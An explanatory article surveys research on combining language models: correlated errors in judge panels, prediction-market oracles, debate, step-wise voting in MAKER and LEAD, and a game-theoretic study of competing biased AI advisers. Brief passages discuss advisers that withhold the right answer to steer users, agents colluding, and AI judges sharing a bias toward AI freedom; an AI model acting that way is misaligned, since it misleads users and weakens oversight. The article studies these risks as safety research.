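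Li and Hai used half of their items to estimate each model's approval rates and the correlations between models. They then chose thresholds for values of κ between ¼ and 4, and tested them on the other half. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 for a simple majority. It fell to 52.50 when they chose the threshold by cost but treated the votes as independent, and to 50.77 when they also allowed for correlation. Taking account of the costs produced more than four-fifths of the total reduction of about 16%. Panels of repeated votes by one model gained only 2%.

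This method has to estimate the approval rates and correlations from cases whose right answer is known. The estimation and test items came from the same four benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on a new kind of case.

Correlation can also make unanimous approval weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval. Suppose judges err together on bad items but judge good items more independently. A good item will then often get a dissenting vote or two, while a bad item that fools one judge tends to fool them all. In Li and Hai's example, nine judges each approve 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones, and eight approvals are better evidence of quality than nine.

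### Panels compared with their best member

The nine judges that Kohli tested came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the four tasks had 1,000 items. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained some observations. For these three tasks, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses to a user.

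| Task | Average *r* | Effective votes | Best judge right | Majority right | Majority right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Removing any one of six of the judges made the majority more accurate. Asking the judges to reason first raised *r* from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

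Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about such sentences. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

A panel of 15 models also did worse than its best member on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kohli cites a broader comparison of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which found that the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on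 some benchmarks.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' claim that the group collectively "knows" the answer. Each question had four options, so if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75<sup>15</sup>). A right answer from one of the models is also of little use without a way to recognise it.

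Comparing a panel with its best member is also a demanding test, because finding the best member requires labelled cases. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy on the legal questions. Their majority vote scored almost ten percentage points higher and was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, and their majority vote scored 72.0%. A panel is a reasonable way for someone without labelled cases to avoid relying on a bad model.

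### A panel that settles prediction markets

One panel did beat all its members, but only slightly. It served as an oracle, the process that determines whether an event occurred so that a prediction market can pay its traders. The exchange Kalshi uses its own staff for this. On Polymarket, anyone can challenge a proposed outcome, and holders of a digital token then vote on the dispute, which takes two to four days. Language models would be faster and cheaper. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that an earlier oracle built on a single model was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only about 84% of political ones.

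Kota gave three models the same 1,189 questions from Kalshi and, for each question, the same set of up to ten documents. Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third is listed as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its tables. Individually, the models answered between 81.2% and 82.4% of the questions correctly. A majority vote was correct on 82.9%, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence was correct on 83.4%.

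The panel gave 12 more correct answers than DeepSeek, the best single model. Kota calls the improvement significant, but the reported tests compare the voting schemes with one another, not with DeepSeek. Many of the 1,189 questions also came from the same underlying markets, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 91% accurate. The average correlation between their errors (*r*) was 0.60, which makes three models worth about 1.4 independent votes.

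It probably helped that the panel's members were almost equally accurate, so a majority of weaker models could not outvote a much stronger one. On legal questions, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%. The members' confidence probably helped too, because it carried some information about which answers were right. Weighting votes by confidence corrected seven of the majority's answers and spoiled one, although a difference that small could be chance.

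### Discussion before voting

If agents exchange arguments before they vote, an agent that has noticed something important can tell the others. But the others can also talk it out of a right answer, and agents that have read one another's arguments are no longer independent.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested voting and discussion among small models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models were given the reference answer and judged whether other answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right on 89.55% of 64,824 judgments, and the best of ten three-judge juries was right on 89.61%.

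In the discussion experiments, three agents first gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Every debate scored below its strongest member judging alone. The best debate between different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. The weaker members might have lowered the score even in a vote without discussion, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of discussion. Debates among copies of a single model are more informative because they have no weaker members. In these, discussion seems to have lowered scores slightly. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, against 87.81% for one copy alone, and Phi-4-mini lost a similar amount.

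Kota reports a much larger loss. In a second version of the oracle, the three models answered separately, read one another's reasoning and then answered again. The final majority was right on 76.1% of the questions, about seven percentage points below the vote without discussion. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading the others.

The record of changed answers does not support that explanation. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading the others' reasoning. Of these changes, 45 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 43 did the reverse. Even before discussion, each model in the version with discussion was right only about 75 to 76% of the time, compared with 81 to 82% in the version without it. Something else must have caused most of the difference, possibly the prompts. In this experiment, discussion required extra computation and brought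 no benefit.

Discussion may work better when agents can check each other's arguments. Kota cites an experiment by Du and colleagues in which accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from roughly 70% to 95% when three agents debated them. An agent can verify a step in another's calculation, but it may have no such way to test another's reading of ambiguous news reports.

### Choosing members, weighting votes and comparing arguments

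A panel's designer can try to choose models that make different mistakes. Turkmen and colleagues start with the most informative model, then repeatedly add the model whose vote provides the most information about the right answer beyond what the votes of the chosen models already provide. A slightly weaker model can therefore be a better addition than a stronger one that repeats the first model's mistakes.

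They tried this with 12 models on 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. The method needs plenty of labelled cases, and they used 80% of the statements to choose the models and learn what each pattern of votes implied about the answer. On the rest, the best panel of five was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. In one run, the best panel contained two models from OpenAI and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, while choosing by accuracy alone led to four OpenAI models in a row.

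That gain is small, and selecting models for difference alone worked less well than ignoring difference. A method that penalised models for giving similar answers brought in some weak ones and levelled off at about 17.3%. Adding every available model also made the results worse, because twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns of votes, too many to learn from the labelled statements.

Weighting the votes did not help Kohli's nine judges much either. Giving more accurate judges more weight, which requires labelled cases, raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method needs no labels because it infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI to 70.7%, probably because it assumes judges err independently, so judges who share a mistake make each other look reliable. A third method used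 labelled cases to set weights based on the correlations between judges. On RewardBench, it closed about a fifth of the gap to the accuracy expected if the judges voted independently, but on AlphaNLI it did worse than a plain majority vote.

All these methods use only the votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, AgentAuditor, that also uses the reasoning behind them. It breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and merges the steps that agents share into a tree that branches wherever they disagree. Where the tree splits, another language model, the auditor, compares the next few steps on each branch and chooses the better-supported branch, so a minority's answer can win.

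Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On grade-school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time. Part of this success may come from adding another solver rather than from comparing arguments, because the auditor can settle a final disagreement by solving the problem itself. The auditor can work without extra training, but Yang and colleagues also trained it on labelled cases to stop it from favouring the more popular branch. The agents were small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the gain may not carry over to stronger ones.

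### Passing disagreements to a person

A panel can leave some questions to people. Kota examined whether agreement and confidence could show which ones the oracle should leave. The next table covers the version without discussion and splits the unanimous answers at the median confidence for all questions.

| Models' answers | Questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
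| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% |

If people decided only the 211 questions that split the panel, the panel would still get 114 of the others wrong, more than half of all its errors. If the panel decided only the unanimous questions with higher confidence, about 12 errors would remain, but people would have to decide 626 questions, more than half of the total.

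Questions can be sorted this way without labelled cases, but estimating how many errors will get through requires them. That number may change with the models or the kind of question. For example, the panel was right on about 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies.

Agreement is least informative when all the models have seen the same incomplete evidence. In one example, three models had to judge whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but their ten documents were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered No because they found no report that it had happened. A person who read only those documents could easily have made the same mistake, so a reviewer also needs to look for new evidence.

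## Voting at each step of a million-step task

Asking one model the same question several times barely helped voting panels, because its votes were almost identical, but the technique worked very well on another kind of task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. All the votes came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

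The principle goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by running many copies of each part and taking majority votes at intermediate steps.

### One move per agent

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

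Small error rates add up quickly over so many moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making 100 correct moves in a row and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making 1,000. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, whose AI lab built MAKER, says that models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, when Apple researchers tested them on this puzzle.

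MAKER gives every move to a new agent, which sees only the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position, and the software passes both to the next agent. No agent reads earlier agents' reasoning, so a confused answer can mislead later agents only if it wins the vote.

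Splitting the task this finely also reduces the number of samples needed for voting. Two responses count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves at a time, the system would need tens of thousands of samples to produce the correct sequence even a few times. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, the cost of running the system grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

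### Voting until one answer leads by *k*

For each move, MAKER keeps collecting answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose an agent is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer it might give. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with *j* votes for the wrong answer and *j* + *k* for the right one. Swapping right and wrong in every vote produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence is more likely than the second by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup>, whatever *j* is, so these are also the overall odds in favour of the right answer. Hence

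$$P(\text{right answer wins a step}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If the steps are independent and equally difficult, the chance of completing *s* steps without an error is

$$P(\text{perfect run}) = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The table applies these formulas to agents that are right 99% of the time and a task of 1,048,575 steps.

| Required lead *k* | Chance of an error at each step | Average votes per step | Chance of a perfect run |
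|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote adds about one vote per step and makes errors about 99 times rarer. A task 99 times as long would therefore need a lead only one vote larger to have the same chance of success.

Assuming a single wrong answer is cautious, because wrong votes do less damage when they are split among different answers. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives an example in which each sample is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% of the time and gives no answer 10% of the time. With 16 samples, the right answer gets the most votes 7.4% of the time if all the wrong samples agree, but 88.7% of the time if each wrong sample is equally likely to give any of 32 wrong answers.

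### Discarding confused answers

MAKER discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or word fragments) and prompts the model again. Meyerson and colleagues found that roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

Long answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but they mattered because the errors tended to fall on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole run. This happened on many more steps when the software accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number of these steps.

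One of the format rules also partly tested correctness. The software rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so a missing or duplicate disk ruled out an answer even if many agents made the same mistake. A designer can add such a rule only if they know a property that every correct answer must have.

The hardest step took 18 votes. In the sample wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the agents read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so they thought disk 14 was on top instead of disk 2 and moved disk 13 onto it. But they wrote disk 13 at different ends of the list, which split their votes between two wrong answers and made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

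### Error rates and cost

Before the full run, the researchers measured how often various models got a single move wrong. They then calculated the lead each model would need for a 95% chance of a perfect run, and what that run would cost.

| Model | Wrong moves | Required lead | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
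| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none is enough | – |

A model that is wrong more than a third of the time could in theory finish the task, but it would be expensive. gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest option, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because the online service that ran it was more reliable.

With an error rate of 0.22%, GPT-4.1 mini would make a mistake about once every 450 moves on its own. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to be chosen, the formula predicts a 99% chance of a perfect run. The single full run reported is too few to confirm that percentage, but it does show that the model was usually wrong on few or no steps, since one such step would probably have ruined the run.

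### Why repeated samples help here

A model's repeated votes are not equally correlated on every task. Fortuna and Bertalanič give a formula for the error correlation *r* between samples from one model. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that a sample is right on case *i*, and let *p̄* be its average over all cases. Then

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ across cases}}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

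So *r* measures how unevenly the model's errors are spread across cases. If a model has a 99% chance of being right on every case, its *r* is 0, and voting can remove almost all of its errors. A model that is always right on 99% of cases and always wrong on the rest has the same accuracy, but its *r* is 1, and voting can remove none of its errors.

GPT-4.1 mini's errors on this puzzle were mostly random slips. Each move has one right answer, which follows from a rule in the prompt, and the model usually applies the rule correctly. When the researchers asked it for the same 10,000 moves twice, it must have made about 22 errors each time, but it got no move wrong both times. On the harder judgments that voting panels faced, models tended to repeat the same mistake, so their most common answer was often wrong.

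This test sampled 10,000 moves, less than 1% of the puzzle, so it could easily have missed a few dozen moves on which the model was usually wrong.

### Steps on which the model is usually wrong

Checkers Jumping, a much shorter puzzle, has such steps. In it, *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a row of 2*n* + 1 cells have to swap sides. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested single-move agents on this puzzle, again with a winning strategy in the prompt. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini completed the puzzle with one sample per move, with voting until one answer led by three votes, and with the researchers' own method, also called LEAD.

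| Checkers per side | Moves | One sample | Lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded about 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers per side it exceeded 50% on a few. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and otherwise goes to the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the right answer's chance of winning to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%.

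Most of the errors came from carrying out a move rather than choosing it. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out one checker when it copied a long row of the same colour. Pushkin and Abbé's voting test did not include MAKER's rules for discarding answers, and they doubt that those rules would catch systematic errors. Their doubt may be too pessimistic here, because a board with a missing checker has the wrong number of cells, and a rule like the one that counted disks would reject it.

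LEAD changes the question as well as repeating it. It first collects several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it prompts the model to play eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards sequences that don't match the moves already made and counts how often each next move appears in the rest.

This works because a move that is hard on its own can be easier as part of a sequence. On its hardest step with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when asked for that move directly, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. However, with 13 checkers per side, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as voting on single moves. Pushkin and Abbé also found that the hard steps largely differed between models, so mixing models might help, although they did not test this.

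### Tasks that are harder to split

The prompt gave MAKER's agents a strategy for solving the puzzle, and a short conventional program could have followed it to make every move. The experiment is therefore evidence about how reliably language models can carry out instructions. Cognizant describes it as the execution of "a known plan" and leaves planning and generating ideas to later work.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step in that direction. They had agents propose ways to split a multiplication problem into simpler ones, vote on the proposals, solve the parts and vote again on how to combine them. As they raised the number of votes an answer needed, GPT-4.1 mini reached 100% accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on products of two six-digit numbers. The agents had to work out the split themselves, but each problem still had a single right answer.

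The paper also suggests that splitting tasks could make AI safer, because an agent that sees only one small step has less opportunity to cause harm or collude with others, but it does not test this with misaligned agents. An agent that divides a task also sees more of it than one that makes a single move, and a bad division could spoil the result even if agents carried out each part perfectly.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting and voting to business work such as processing financial documents, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. The system runs each small task on several models, groups answers that mean the same thing and collects more answers when the vote is close. The researchers, who work for the AI agent developer Lyzr, report 3.4 errors per million tasks, a 14,700-fold improvement over one agent.

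That ratio is an error rate of 5% divided by 3.4 per million. The theory behind it assumes that agents err independently and that each small task has one correct result that someone can check. If all the models misread the same one document in every 200, there would be at least 5,000 errors per million, however many models voted.

Judging the quality of AI work is even less clear-cut. A common approach is to turn one broad judgment into a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a coding agent read a file before editing it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with human annotators' answers on 2,458 such questions about research reports and coding sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding, at 89.4%. Each score is the average of a model's accuracy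 on requirements that the work met and its accuracy on those it did not.

On coding, all six models tested did worse when a prompt contained four or five questions instead of one, often by more than ten percentage points. On research reports, the differences were smaller and went in both directions.

Repeated voting helped less. With three to nine votes from the same model, scores on reports never rose by more than 1.2 points. On coding, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained up to 4.5 points and three other models gained up to about 3, mostly within the first five votes. But gpt-oss-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes and scored 3.6 points lower with nine than with one.

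To explain this decline, Peng and colleagues separated the questions that gpt-oss-120B usually got right from those it usually got wrong. On the second group, about a fifth of the total, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of nine was never right. The majority's score had to be zero, because the researchers had sorted the questions by whether most of those same nine votes were correct. The 10.5% is more informative, since it means the model made the same mistake on these questions almost every time.

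Some judgments did not fit this format, so Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including any that depended on personal preference. A list of questions also covers only what its writers thought of, so a program can pass every check and still contain a flaw they missed.

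## Competition among advisers with different biases

Voting on small steps corrects accidental errors, but it does nothing about an agent that knows the right answer and wants the user to choose another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first posted September 2025) studies whether a person can still get good advice from several such agents. In the paper's model, a user has to choose an action, such as a treatment, without knowing the state of the world, such as the patient's illness. Several AI advisers know more about the state, but each has its own preferences about what the user does.

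A user who consults several advisers can provably do almost as well as with a single perfectly aligned one, even if none of the advisers is close to aligned. This requires that the advisers compete and that their biases cancel out.

### Biases that cancel out

Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility from action *a* in state *y*, and *U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *y*) the utility of adviser *i*, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The biases cancel out if there are weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that, for every action and state,

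$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the largest error that the weighted average makes anywhere. The constant does not change which option is best because it adds the same amount to every option.

Collina and colleagues describe this condition using a convex hull. If you mark some points on a sheet of paper and stretch a rubber band around them, the area inside the band is their convex hull. It consists of all the weighted averages of the points. A utility function is a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of action and state. Apart from the constant, the user's point has to lie in or near the hull of the advisers' points, but it can be far from each of them.

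Their main example is a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI wants the patient to do well but also wants to sell its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three drugs, and an adviser's utility is the patient's benefit plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. For one patient, the figures might be these:

| Drug prescribed | Patient's benefit | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C | Advisers' average |
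|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Each adviser prefers its own sponsor's drug, although drug A is best for the patient. But every prescription gives the bonus to exactly one adviser, so the advisers' average payoff is always the patient's benefit plus 0.1. The condition therefore holds exactly, with equal weights and *c* = −0.1.

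The biases need not be equally strong. If the bonuses were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would make each contribute 0.06. Unlike in a weighted vote, nobody has to set these weights, because it is enough that suitable ones exist.

If the maker of drug C has no adviser, the condition holds only approximately. With equal weights on the other two advisers, the average overstates the benefits of A and B by 0.15 each but does not overstate the benefit of C. The best constant is halfway between these errors, which leaves an ε of 0.075.

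### A bias that every adviser shares

Now suppose the advisers earn a commission on the price of whatever the doctor prescribes, whoever makes it. Prescribing a costly drug instead of a cheap one adds 0.2 to the first adviser's utility, 0.3 to the second's and 0.4 to the third's. Any weighted average of these biases is at least 0.2, and adding a constant can't remove the bias because it changes the utility of both drugs equally. The smallest possible ε is 0.1, half of that minimum.

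Suppose also that the doctor would prescribe the costly drug to everyone without advice, and that the cheap drug would be better for some patients by 0.1. All three advisers still prefer the costly drug for those patients, so none of them gains by telling the doctor that the cheap one is better. Adding a fourth adviser on commission would not change this, but adding one that works for an insurer might. If that adviser placed an extra value of 0.2 on a cheap prescription, its bias would exactly offset the first adviser's.

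Economists had found something similar much earlier. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) analysed a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed but biased experts, one after the other. They found that consulting the second expert is always worthwhile if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

Commercial AI advisers probably share some biases. For example, they all cost money to run, and in the model of *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026), a provider that minimises its costs may send a question to a cheaper model even when a more successful one would be better for the user. AI systems that judge other AI systems could share a bias too. If every judge favours giving AI systems more freedom, adding judges from other developers won't cancel that preference.

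### Why some adviser gains from honesty

In the game, each adviser first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how it will reply to anything the user might say. Releasing a language model with fixed weights is one such commitment. The user learns all the rules, then decides how to question the advisers and what to do with their answers. Collina and colleagues examine the Nash equilibria of this game, in which no adviser could do better by changing only its own rule.

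Suppose the advisers' rules lead the doctor to prescribe drug B to the patient in the table. If one adviser revealed that drug A is better, the doctor would switch. Adviser A would gain 0.4, adviser C would gain 0.1 and adviser B would lose 0.2. The average gain is 0.1, the same as the patient's, because the advisers' average utility is the patient's benefit plus a constant. So whenever more information would help patients overall, at least one adviser gains by supplying it, and rules under which the advisers withhold it can't be an equilibrium.

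The general proof compares an equilibrium with what would happen if one adviser switched to the rule a perfectly aligned adviser would use. Since no adviser gains by switching, each adviser's expected utility satisfies

$$E_{\text{switch}}[U_i] \le E_{\text{equilibrium}}[U_i]$$

Multiplying each inequality by the adviser's weight and adding them up gives the same inequality for the weighted average. That average is within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant, which cancels. Hence

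$$E_{\text{switch}}[u] - \varepsilon \le E_{\text{equilibrium}}[u] + \varepsilon$$

The user therefore does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. In the example without drug C's maker, the user could lose at most 0.15.

The inequalities can be added only if the switch leads to the same outcome whichever adviser makes it. The paper's three main theorems meet this requirement in different ways.

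### What each theorem assumes about the user

The first theorem assumes that the user consults every adviser and responds perfectly to what they say. It also assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser can lead the user to the best action that everyone's information supports, for instance by revealing everything it knows. The user then takes that action no matter which adviser reveals it. If the honest adviser could convey only part of what it knows, the user would use the other advisers' messages to fill the gaps, and the outcome would depend on which adviser had switched.

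The second theorem requires only that honest conversation bring the user's estimates close to the truth. But a perfectly rational user can react very differently to almost identical estimates, because they always choose the action with the higher estimate, whether the estimates are 0.501 and 0.500 or 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem therefore assumes that the user follows a smoother rule called quantal response, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>λμ</sup>, where μ is the action's estimated utility. If λ is 10 and two actions have estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, the user picks the one with the higher estimate 73% of the time. The user also reports their current estimates honestly in every round. Under these assumptions, small differences in what the user learns cause only small differences in behaviour.

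The full version of this result also assumes that the user's information overlaps with the advisers', so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The user loses up to 2ε as before, up to ln(number of actions)/λ from sometimes choosing a worse action, and a further amount from imperfect estimates. The bound on this last loss is extremely loose. With only two actions, the formula would require more than 10<sup>21</sup> rounds of conversation to guarantee that the last two losses together stay below 0.3. Real conversations may well do better, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

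In the third theorem, the user evaluates every adviser and consults only the one that offers the highest expected utility. If an equilibrium left the user more than 2ε worse off than a perfectly aligned adviser would, the user would choose any adviser that switched to the aligned rule and ignore the others. The outcome would therefore be the same whichever adviser switched. This is why the theorem needs the fewest assumptions. The information does not have to overlap, honest advice does not have to reveal the best possible action, and the user never has to reconcile conflicting messages.

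The theorem also assumes that rejected advisers still care about what the user does. A drug company wants to sell its drug no matter who recommends it, so its adviser has a reason to win the doctor back with better advice. The model does not cover a company that mainly wants subscriptions.

### Advisers that ignore one another

Having several biased advisers is not enough if each acts as though it were the only one. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant, 1 for acquitting a guilty one and nothing for a conviction. The two lawyers' utilities add up to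 the judge's, so their biases cancel exactly.

A judge with no evidence would convict everyone, so a prosecutor who ignores the defence has no reason to reveal anything. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. A defendant described as innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge, who acquits in a tie, lets them go. The judge averages only 5/3 instead of 2, even though they hear from both sides.

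A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would speak up, because revealing exactly which defendants were guilty would double the prosecutor's average from 2/3 to 4/3. Accusing most of the innocent defendants as well would raise that average further, but the defence could then gain by revealing who was innocent. Under the first theorem, the two lawyers are in equilibrium only when every verdict is correct.

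### How closely mixtures of models match people

Collina and colleagues tested whether real models satisfy the hull condition by measuring, on three datasets, how well weighted combinations of model ratings predicted a user's ratings.

For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, GPT-4.1 mini simulated the user by rating 1,000 actions from the standpoint of an ordinary person with common sense. The advisers were the same model run with 100 reworded prompts. The best non-negative weighting of the advisers had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's. For MovieLens, a database of film ratings, the user was the average human viewer, and the reduction was about 75%. The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. Results were similar when the prompts gave the advisers different outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian, a legal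 analyst or a fan of action films.

The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys. The users were 50 randomly chosen respondents from each survey, and the advisers were nine language models. The best non-negative combination of the models consistently came closer to the respondents than the best single model did.

These results support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than any of its parts. They are weaker evidence for the condition itself, because it limits the largest error over all actions and states, and the researchers measured average squared error. A 52% reduction in squared error is also only about a 31% reduction in the typical error. In the ETHICS test, the user and the advisers were the same model, so any moral blind spot of GPT-4.1 mini would not show up as an error.

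Simple averages did poorly, and on MovieLens the average was worse than the best single adviser. This matters for one hopeful argument in the paper. If every developer aims for the user's utility and misses at random, the average of many models will be close to it. With *A* actions, *Y* states and a permitted failure probability δ, it is enough to have

$$k > \frac{\ln(2AY/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

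independent advisers. For 10 actions, 100 states, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 530. The argument assumes that the misses are independent and average out to zero, but language models on voting panels shared many of their errors.

### Simulated competition

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one adviser. They used two invented tables of utilities and one based on MovieLens, where each adviser represented the fans of one film genre. Every adviser began with the recommendations that suited it best, and the user picked the adviser whose recommendations were most useful. The others then looked for recommendations that both they and the user would prefer to the current ones, and this continued until no adviser could find any.

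One of the invented tables shows how this can work. In each of three states, the user gets 0.92 from the best action and 0.78 from a compromise. Every adviser values the compromise at 0.70. Advisers 1, 2 and 3 value the best action at 0.95 in the state that matches their number, but at only 0.10 in the other two. If the states are equally likely, competition can go like this:

| Adviser chosen | Recommends the best action in | User's average utility |
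|---|---|---|
| 1 | state 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | states 1 and 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | all three states | 0.92 |

Adviser 2 would rather not recommend the best action in state 1, but it has to match adviser 1 there to win the user. Its gain in state 2 more than makes up for this, raising its own average from 0.50 to 0.58. Adviser 3 then wins the user from adviser 2 in the same way.

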